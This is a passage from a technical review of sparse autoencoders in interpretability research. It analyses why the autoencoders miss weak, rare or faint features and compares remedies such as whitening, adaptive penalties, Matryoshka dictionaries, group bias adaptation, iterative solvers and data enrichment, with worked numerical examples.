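The autoencoders also brought out variation that was weak in the original dimensions. For a typical latent, 23–32% of the variance was between pixels less than 640 metres apart, compared with 9% for an original dimension. But latents with random, untrained decoder directions were active on similarly fine scales. Benson and colleagues conclude that the shift to finer scales comes from sparsity rather than from learning the right directions.

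None of these comparisons measures how strong concept signals are in real models. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) come closer to doing so in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*. In experiments that did not involve autoencoders, they used labelled examples to find concept directions in image and text models, then compared activations along each direction for tokens inside and outside the concept. For one set of images, even at the best layer, only about 40% of the tokens inside a concept had activations above the 98th percentile of those outside it.

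If both groups were Gaussian with equal spread, this would imply a signal-to-noise ratio of about 1.8, well below the 4 to 5 typical of SynthSAEBench. By the earlier formula, the detector with the fewest errors would catch only about 5% of firings for a concept present on 1% of tokens. This estimate is rough because it combines many concepts, and because a label may cover a whole object even if the model represents the concept at only some of the object's tokens.

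The signals were also far from Gaussian. Most images containing a concept had at least one token with an unusually high activation, so Goldberg and colleagues could often detect the concept even though most of the image's tokens looked like background. A latent that fires only on the strongest tokens might likewise miss most of a concept's occurrences and still identify most images or passages that contain it.

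### Finding unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues argue that comparisons with probes test the wrong use of autoencoders. Training a probe requires choosing a concept in advance and labeling examples of it, while an autoencoder can produce a list of candidate concepts. In one application they describe, researchers trained an autoencoder on representations of news headlines, chose the latents that best predicted how many readers engaged with a headline, and had a language model describe them. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives, including topic models and directly prompting a language model.

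They also point out that a latent can be useful here without being reliable. Once it has led researchers to a concept, they can label the data for that concept directly and stop using the latent. Low recall therefore matters less than it does in detection, as long as the latent fires often enough for someone to notice the pattern.

How much this helps depends on the feature's strength. Suppose a concept appears in 1% of texts and affects some outcome, and its latent works as well as the detector with the fewest errors. False firings dilute the measured effect, and missed firings reduce the number of examples. To reach the same statistical significance as with perfect detection, the number of texts must be larger by a factor of about

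1 / (recall × precision)

This is about 1.1 for a signal-to-noise ratio of 5, about 15 for a ratio of 2, and about 86,000 for a ratio of 1. A value of 15 may be manageable with a large collection of texts. So the argument works for moderately weak concepts that have a latent, but not for very faint ones.

It also doesn't help with a concept that has no latent, because that concept never appears in the list and the later checks cover only listed concepts. If researchers already knew the concept, they could label examples and train a probe on the original activations, which may still contain the information. They can't label examples of an unknown concept, so the autoencoder's omission is hardest to repair in the use that Peng and colleagues recommend. Absorption can also mislead researchers. If a latent represents a weak concept together with a stronger one, its description may mention only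 the stronger one, and researchers would then label and test the wrong concept.

Missing weak features matters more for some purposes than for others. Each good new hypothesis about headlines is useful, even if the list is incomplete. But Peng and colleagues also propose using autoencoders to find undesirable behaviours in language models. There, a behaviour's absence from the list is not good evidence that the model lacks it, because the corresponding feature may have been too weak to get a latent.

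## Methods meant to recover weak features

Sparse autoencoders miss weak features for several reasons, so a method that removes one cause can leave the others. For example, TopK, JumpReLU and gated autoencoders avoid shrinkage but still drop small activations. Other proposals change the penalty on each latent, the scale of the activations, the way latents divide up the features, the encoder or the training data.

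### A separate penalty for each latent

The adaptive elastic net, which Chaudhry and colleagues propose as a remedy for dead latents, has the loss

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ wᵢaᵢ + λ₂‖a‖²

The last term is a small penalty on squared activations. It makes the best activations change more smoothly with the input when decoder directions overlap. The weights wᵢ are there to reduce shrinkage. During training, the method keeps a running average āᵢ of each latent's activation, including the zeros when the latent is silent, and sets

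wᵢ = (ā_ref / āᵢ)^γ

where ā_ref is the mean of āᵢ over the most active 5% of latents. For Llama 3.1 8B, Chaudhry and colleagues used γ = ½ and kept the weights between 0.01 and 10. All weights start at 1 and move to these values only after a warm-up period, so that latents with a poor starting point have time to learn.

A latent that fires on a fraction p of inputs with activation a has āᵢ = pa. Its penalty is therefore higher if its feature is rare, faint or both. (In discussing their results on Pythia, Chaudhry and colleagues write that highly active latents receive the stronger penalty, but their formula does the opposite.)

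Under the ordinary L1 penalty, a feature's firing rate doesn't affect its best activation, but with adaptive weights it does. Suppose λ = 0.3 and the most active latents represent features with s = 5 and p = 0.1. Their average activation is 0.1 × 4.7 = 0.47, which gives them a weight of 1. A rare feature with s = 10 and p = 0.001 would have an activation of 9.7 under the ordinary penalty, a loss of 3%. Under the adaptive penalty, its weight starts at about 7. This lowers the activation, which raises the weight further, until they settle at a weight of 7.8 and an activation of 7.6, a loss of 24%. With λ = 1, the weight rises to its limit of 10 and the activation falls to zero, whereas under the ordinary penalty it would be 9.

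Every latent outside the top 5% has an average activation no higher than ā_ref, so its weight is at least 1. At the same λ, at least 95% of latents therefore have a penalty no smaller than the ordinary one. Lowering λ can offset this overall, but the weakest latents still shrink the most. On Pythia-70m with about 128 active latents, the adaptive elastic net's reconstructions had 88% of the original activations' total magnitude, compared with 95% for TopK.

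Chaudhry and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the method identifies the real features and removes shrinkage. The proof assumes a minimum signal, meaning that each real feature's average activation exceeds some constant c. They defend this assumption by arguing that the rest of the activation would obscure any fainter feature. However, GPT-2's low-variance dimensions have a large joint effect on its output, so a faint feature can still matter.

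The assumption is also stricter than it looks. With γ = ½ and a maximum weight of 10, the proof requires λ to be far above 0.1 but far below √c, so c must be far above 0.01, but the rare feature in the example has an average activation of only 0.01. The result covers which latents are ever active, not which ones should fire on a given input. In the proof's limit, the L1 penalty vanishes for every real feature, so it no longer restricts how many fire together.

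In the synthetic test with heavily overlapping directions, the adaptive elastic net had fewer dead latents than TopK. It explained 51% of the variance with about 16 active latents and 67% with about 32, compared with 47% and 55% for TopK. On language models, it explained less variance than TopK in every comparison. On Llama 3.1 8B with about 32 active latents, 55% of its latents were dead and it explained only 20% of the variance, while TopK had 88% dead latents and explained 51%.

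Chaudhry and colleagues did not report whether the revived latents matched true features, even for the synthetic data, where they knew the features. On Pythia with about 32 active latents, the 90th percentile of similarity between latents was 0.63, up from 0.33 with TopK, so some of the revived latents may largely repeat others.

### Whitening the activations

Whitening rescales activations so that they vary equally in every direction. It subtracts the mean, rotates the activations onto their principal axes and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation τ. The technique is standard in classical sparse coding. Sarawatula and Klindt (2026) tested it on sparse autoencoders in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*. Their autoencoder works with whitened activations and applies the L1 penalty to them, but they convert the reconstruction back to the original scale before measuring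 the error.

Whether a weak feature survives depends heavily on whether the error is measured in the original space or the whitened space. Suppose a feature of magnitude s lies along a principal axis with standard deviation τ, and decoder columns have length one in the whitened space. A latent with activation a then contributes τa to the final reconstruction. If the error is measured in the original space, the loss for that feature is ½(s − τa)² + λa, and the feature survives only if s > λ/τ. If the error is measured in the whitened space, the loss is ½(s/τ − a)² + λa, and the threshold is λτ. With λ = 1, the smallest surviving magnitudes are as follows.

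| | High-variance axis (τ = 2) | Low-variance axis (τ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| No whitening | 1 | 1 |
| Whitening, error on the original scale | 0.5 | 2 |
| Whitening, error on the whitened scale | 2 | 0.5 |

In an L1 autoencoder, Sarawatula and Klindt's version makes features along low-variance axes harder to recover, relative to those along high-variance axes. Whitening the error as well would make them relatively easier to recover.

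With TopK, whitening can help a weak feature rank among the activations that are kept. A feature of magnitude 1.5 on an axis with τ = 0.5 has a whitened activation of 1.5/0.5 = 3. A feature of magnitude 4 on an axis with τ = 2 has a whitened activation of 4/2 = 2, so it ranks below the weaker feature after whitening.

Whitening does not make the feature easier to distinguish from noise, though. Along a single axis, it divides s and σ by the same number. More generally, if the noise has covariance Σ, the best signal-to-noise ratio that any linear detector can reach for a feature with direction f is

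s√(fᵀΣ⁻¹f)

An invertible linear map M changes f to Mf and Σ to MΣMᵀ, and these changes cancel in the formula.

Whitening can make the best detector easier to find. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 3 along one axis and 0.3 along another, and a feature of magnitude 1 points halfway between them. A reading along the feature's own direction has a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.47. Tilting the encoder towards the less noisy axis raises the ratio to 2.37. After whitening, a reading along the feature's new direction reaches 2.37 without tilting. An ordinary encoder can learn the same tilt from unwhitened data, but a latent with tied weights cannot.

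Sarawatula and Klindt evaluated autoencoders for Pythia-160m and Gemma 2 2B on SAEBench, a collection of benchmarks. The table shows averages over models, widths and sparsity levels.

| | L1 | L1, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a classifier using one latent | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Removing spurious correlations | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Disrupting one class without affecting others | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |
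| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |

Whitening improved single-latent classifiers by about the same amount for L1 and TopK autoencoders. On two other tests, only L1 autoencoders made large relative gains, and the changes for TopK were not statistically significant. Even with whitening, L1 autoencoders scored below TopK autoencoders without it on those tests. Whitening also reduced explained variance by about 5% in relative terms. The L1 comparison used the same values of λ with and without whitening, so the number of active latents may have differed.

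These tests use known concepts and do not sort them by strength, so the gains may have little to do with weak features. Sarawatula and Klindt acknowledge that whitening may devote capacity to noisy directions. Estimation error can add to this. For Gemma, they estimated the variances from 32,768 activations in 2,304 dimensions. In pure noise of that size, the smallest estimated variance would be about 46% too low, so whitening would amplify that direction too much. (Delisle and Tan's bypass is a narrower intervention, since it removes only the dominant direction.)

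### Reweighting the reconstruction error

Cui and colleagues rescale the errors and leave the activations as they are. Their loss is

‖Γ(x − x̂)‖²

where Γ is a diagonal matrix with a weight γᵢ for each coordinate. Their theory compares this loss with the error in the true features' magnitudes, and attributes much of the difference to interference between features that share a coordinate. They therefore recommend weights near 1 for coordinates that carry a single feature and smaller weights for coordinates that carry several.

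Nobody knows how many features each coordinate of a real activation carries, so the method sets each coordinate's weight to γᵢ = vᵢ^α, where vᵢ is the coordinate's variance and α is adjustable. This assumes that coordinates with higher variance carry fewer features. The paper's example of feature shrinking shows how the assumption can fail. In that example, one coordinate carries one feature, and the other carries two that point in opposite directions. If all three features vary equally and independently, the shared coordinate has twice the variance and so receives the larger weight, although under the theory it should receive the smaller one.

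The rule also makes learning weak features lower the loss by less. With α = 1, squared errors in a coordinate with variance 0.1 count 1% as much as those in a coordinate with variance 1. If an L1 penalty were added, which Cui and colleagues leave out of their theory, a feature along the low-variance coordinate would have a threshold of λ/γᵢ², or 100λ.

In synthetic tests, the weighted loss brought the latents' activations closer to the true magnitudes when features were not very sparse. On Pythia-160m, weighting with α = 1 raised an interpretability score by an average of 3.8 percentage points across the 12 layers. To compute this score, one language model describes the texts that most strongly activate a latent, and a second is graded on how well it uses that description to predict which other texts activate the latent. The score measures how coherent the existing latents are, so a missing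 weak feature does not lower it.

### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka autoencoders are designed to keep general features from disappearing into more specific ones. Their loss adds up the reconstruction errors of several nested sets of latents.

Nesting discourages absorption, as the earlier example shows. The background feature has B = 10, and the weak feature has s = 1.5 and fires on half of the inputs where the background feature fires. Suppose the smaller set contains one latent for the background feature. If that latent switched off whenever the weak feature was present, the smaller set's error on those inputs would be ½(10² + 1.5²), or about 51. That error is far larger than any saving from absorption, so the latent keeps firing.

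The smaller set still has no latent for the weak feature, which encourages mixing. Suppose a second latent, outside the smaller set, points along the weak feature. If the first latent points only along the background feature, the two sets' errors add up to 0.56 per background firing. If the first latent also adds 0.5 units of the weak feature each time it fires, the total falls to about 0.38. The second latent then adds the remaining 1.0 when the weak feature is present, but when the weak feature is absent, the reconstruction still contains 0.5 units of it.

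A weak feature that fires independently gains less from nesting. A latent in the smallest set can reduce every error in the loss, while one outside the smaller sets reduces only the full autoencoder's error. With four sets, this can multiply a strong feature's advantage by up to four. Sarawatula and Klindt cite earlier SAEBench results in which Matryoshka autoencoders scored best on several interpretability tests despite poorer reconstruction. Nested sets suit common, general features, so an autoencoder can score well on average and still miss weak ones.

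### Fixing directions in advance

Feature anchoring constrains some learned features to known directions. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes it because several dictionaries can reconstruct the activations equally well, including some that match none of the true features. The paper reports that anchoring improves feature recovery on synthetic benchmarks and real representations.

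An anchor can stop a stronger feature from taking over a weak feature's latent. In the earlier example of two features with magnitudes of 5 and 1.5, a shared latent that started halfway between them turned almost completely towards the strong one. If the latent's decoder column instead stays fixed along the weak feature, the encoder with the lowest error responds to the weak feature and ignores the strong one.

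A correct decoder direction does not lower the L1 threshold or reduce noise on individual inputs. It also does not help recover features whose directions nobody has found.

### Assigning latents to firing rates

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) introduces group bias adaptation, which reserves latents for features of different frequencies. The method has no L1 penalty and uses each latent's bias to control how often that latent fires.

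1. Divide the latents into groups and give each group a target firing rate. By default there are ten groups, with targets from 10% down to 0.1%.
2. Train the encoder and decoder directions on reconstruction error, but leave the biases out of gradient descent.
3. Every 50 training steps, measure how often each latent has fired. Lower the bias of any latent above its group's target, by an amount proportional to its largest recent pre-activation.
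4. Raise the bias of any latent that fires on fewer than one input in a million, by an amount proportional to the average of those largest values across its group.

The target is mainly an upper limit, since latents that fire at rates between one in a million and the target keep their current bias. Step 4 can reactivate latents that almost never fire, because it does not depend on a gradient through the ReLU.

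Chen and colleagues prove that a simplified version of the method recovers every feature direction. This version has one group and a fixed bias, and its latents learn independently. The proof also requires random Gaussian feature directions, few active features per input, and similar firing rates for all features. Three of the proof's conditions matter most for weak features.

The first is strength. Let h be a feature's magnitude relative to the total length of the input's feature magnitudes, measured on its stronger firings. With n features and a target firing rate q, the number of latents needed is at least about

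n · (1/q)^(1/h²)

If three equally strong features fire together, each has h ≈ 0.58. With q = 0.01, the theorem's sufficient condition is then a million latents per feature, or 10²⁴ if h is halved. Fewer can be enough. In simulations where latents could influence one another, Chen and colleagues needed at most about three per feature, though the number needed still grew roughly exponentially with 1/h².

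The guarantee also depends on the target. A latent is most likely to learn a feature if its target is above the feature's firing rate but below roughly the square root of that rate. For a feature that fires on 0.1% of inputs, this range is about 0.1% to 3%. Using several groups makes it more likely that some latents have a suitable target.

Finally, the proof excludes features that often fire together. The share of a feature's firings that coincide with those of any one other feature must be well below 1/√n. In a simulation with 256 features, where this limit is about 6%, recovery fell sharply as co-occurrence approached the limit. The poodle and dog features from earlier far exceed it, because the dog feature fires every time the poodle feature does.

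Chen and colleagues also ran one of the few experiments that test rarity and faintness separately. They made half of 384 features weaker than the rest, first by lowering their firing rates and then by lowering their magnitudes. With a single group, recovery of the weak half dropped sharply once they fired less than 30% as often as the others. With several groups, the autoencoder still recovered a fair share of them even when they fired less than 10% as often. When the features differed in magnitude, using several groups gave no clear advantage over using one.

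We would expect this from the earlier noise model. Suppose a feature is active on 1% of inputs, and a latent points exactly along it, with a bias that makes the latent fire on 1% of inputs too. When s/σ = 5, about 95% of the latent's firings coincide with the feature. When s/σ = 1, only about 9% do, so the latent misses about 91% of the feature's occurrences.

On the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, group bias adaptation balanced sparsity and reconstruction as well as TopK and better than an L1 autoencoder, and it did not need a carefully chosen sparsity setting. Its latents were also more consistent across training runs than TopK's, although the L1 autoencoder's were more consistent still in three of four comparisons. Those comparisons covered only the 0.05% or 0.3% of latents with the highest peak activations or the most distinctive ones, so they provide little evidence about latents for weak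 features.

### Solving for the activations

Groups and anchors help latents learn suitable directions, but a single-pass encoder can still miss a feature because of interference. Consistent sparse coding, the approach behind Choi and colleagues' ConSDL, uses an iterative solver instead. Starting from a = 0, a basic version of such a solver repeats

a ← max(0, a + η(Dᵀ(x − Da) − λ))

where η is a step size. Each step measures how well the latents' directions match what the current reconstruction leaves unexplained. FISTA, the solver in ConSDL, is a faster version.

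Suppose a strong feature of magnitude 10 and a weak one of magnitude 1.5 fire together, and their directions have a cosine similarity of −0.2. The reading along the weak feature's direction is 1.5 − 0.2 × 10 = −0.5, so an encoder that uses this direction misses it. With η = λ = 1, the first step of the solver misses it as well and sets the strong latent to 8.7. The second step removes the interference that this explains, and the weak latent's activation rises to

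−0.5 + 0.2 × 8.7 − 1 = 0.24

After further steps, the magnitudes settle at 8.75 and 0.25. ConSDL then recalculates the active latents' magnitudes without the penalty and gets the correct values, 10 and 1.5.

The recalculation removes shrinkage, but the weak feature first has to pass the threshold, which is 1.25 in this example, so a feature of magnitude 1.2 would still be missed. An ordinary encoder could also tilt away from this one strong feature, but a single fixed tilt cannot cancel every combination of many overlapping features.

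ConSDL did well on noiseless synthetic data with a latent for every feature. When the data is noisy or some features have no latent, a solver can use the wrong latents to fit what is left over, as matching pursuit did on SynthSAEBench. On real models, Engels and colleagues found that using an iterative solver with existing dictionaries gave only a small improvement.

Computation is another limitation. Chaudhry and colleagues think deep encoders that imitate such solvers are impractical for large language models. Nelson and colleagues trained a five-step encoder, but on a small model, Pythia-160m.

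### Training on more examples of a concept

Developers can also keep the autoencoder's design and train it on data where the feature is more common. Suppose a feature has s = 2 and σ = 1, and normally fires on 0.1% of inputs. Selecting texts about the concept raises this to 20%. If the rest of the activations stay similar, the change has these effects.

| | Ordinary data | Enriched data |
|---|---|---|
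| Firing rate p | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| Magnitude s | 2 | 2 |
| Variance p(1−p)s² | 0.004 | 0.64 |
| Samples PCA needs in 768 dimensions | 48 million | 1,900 |
| Loss a latent saves per input (λ = 1) | 0.0005 | 0.1 |
| Recall of the error-minimising detector | 0.7% | 62% |

Enrichment raises the feature's variance 160-fold, and the feature's latent reduces the average loss by 200 times as much as on ordinary inputs. Enrichment helps mainly by removing inputs that contribute noise but no signal, not by supplying more examples of the feature. The 1,900 enriched inputs contain fewer than 400 firings, while the 48 million ordinary inputs contain about 48,000.

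Making a feature fire more often doesn't change its magnitude or signal-to-noise ratio, so a feature with s = 0.8 would still be below an L1 threshold of 1. The improvement in recall also depends on the higher firing rate. If developers applied the same detector to ordinary data, it would still catch 62% of the feature's firings, but only about 1.4% of its detections would be correct. They would need to raise the threshold again, which would bring recall back to 0.7%.

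Too much enrichment is counterproductive because the variance peaks at p = 0.5. At p = 0.95 it is lower than at p = 0.2, and the offset c accounts for most of the feature. Selection can also create new correlations. If developers find texts by searching for a keyword, the concept and the keyword will nearly always occur together, which makes absorption more likely.

Enriching the data requires knowing enough about a concept to find inputs that contain it, but not knowing the concept's direction or having a label for every token. Training on a whole domain, such as medical text, requires even less knowledge, and it can make unknown features more common if they belong to that domain.

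### Comparing two datasets

Contrastive training uses a second dataset in which the concept is absent or less common. One simple approach is to subtract the comparison data's covariance from the target data's and look for directions with the most variance left over. If the datasets otherwise match, the background cancels and the feature's direction keeps a variance of

[p₁(1 − p₁) − p₀(1 − p₀)]s²

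where p₁ and p₀ are its firing rates in the target and comparison data. A contrastive autoencoder could apply the same idea by rewarding latents that respond more to the target data. With finite samples, some noise remains, because the sampling errors of the two datasets add instead of cancelling.

Subtracting the activations of matched inputs, which are nearly identical except that one lacks the concept, can remove much of the background from each example. Comparing whole datasets does not do this. If the noise in the two activations has a correlation of 0.9, their difference has noise of only σ√(2 × 0.1) ≈ 0.45σ, so a feature with s/σ = 1 has a ratio of about 2.2 in the difference. This works because most of the noise comes from other features, which both inputs share. Pairing helps with learning the feature's direction, but the trained latent must still detect the concept in ordinary inputs,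 which have no partner.

Any other difference between the datasets also remains after the subtraction, so the latents that stand out may respond to wording or style, as in Ma and colleagues' comparison of reasoning text with web text.

### Using labels

With labelled examples, researchers can estimate a feature's direction without an autoencoder, using the difference between the two groups' averages as in the first section. For a feature with s/σ = 1 in 768 dimensions, 20,000 examples split equally between the groups would give an estimate with a cosine similarity of about 0.93 to the true direction. This estimate could then be used to anchor a latent.

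Labelling requires more prior knowledge than enrichment, because someone has to decide whether each example contains the concept. The estimated direction also includes any other differences between the examples with the concept and those without it. Even with a perfect direction, s/σ is still 1, and at that ratio the error-minimising detector catches almost none of the firings of a feature with p = 0.01. Combining readings from several tokens can help if the concept persists across them. Averaging 25 tokens with independent noise would raise the ratio from 1 to 5, but neighbouring tokens share much of their context, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

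### Which methods address which failures

| Failure | Methods that can help | What remains for weak features |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage | TopK, JumpReLU, gated autoencoders, or recalculating magnitudes without the penalty | Activations below the threshold stay at zero. The adaptive elastic net can shrink rare and faint features more. |
| Thresholding | A lower λ, or whitening both the activations and the error | More noise also passes the threshold. |
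| Noise | Enriched data, matched pairs or labels for learning the direction, and an iterative solver for interference from known features | The signal-to-noise ratio on a single ordinary input is still limited. |
| Absorption | Matryoshka autoencoders, and possibly anchoring | Latents in the smaller sets can still mix features. Group bias adaptation's guarantee excludes features that often fire together. |
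| Lack of latents | Group bias adaptation or enriched data for rare features, and anchoring for known directions | Faint features still reduce the loss very little, and unknown ones cannot have anchors. |
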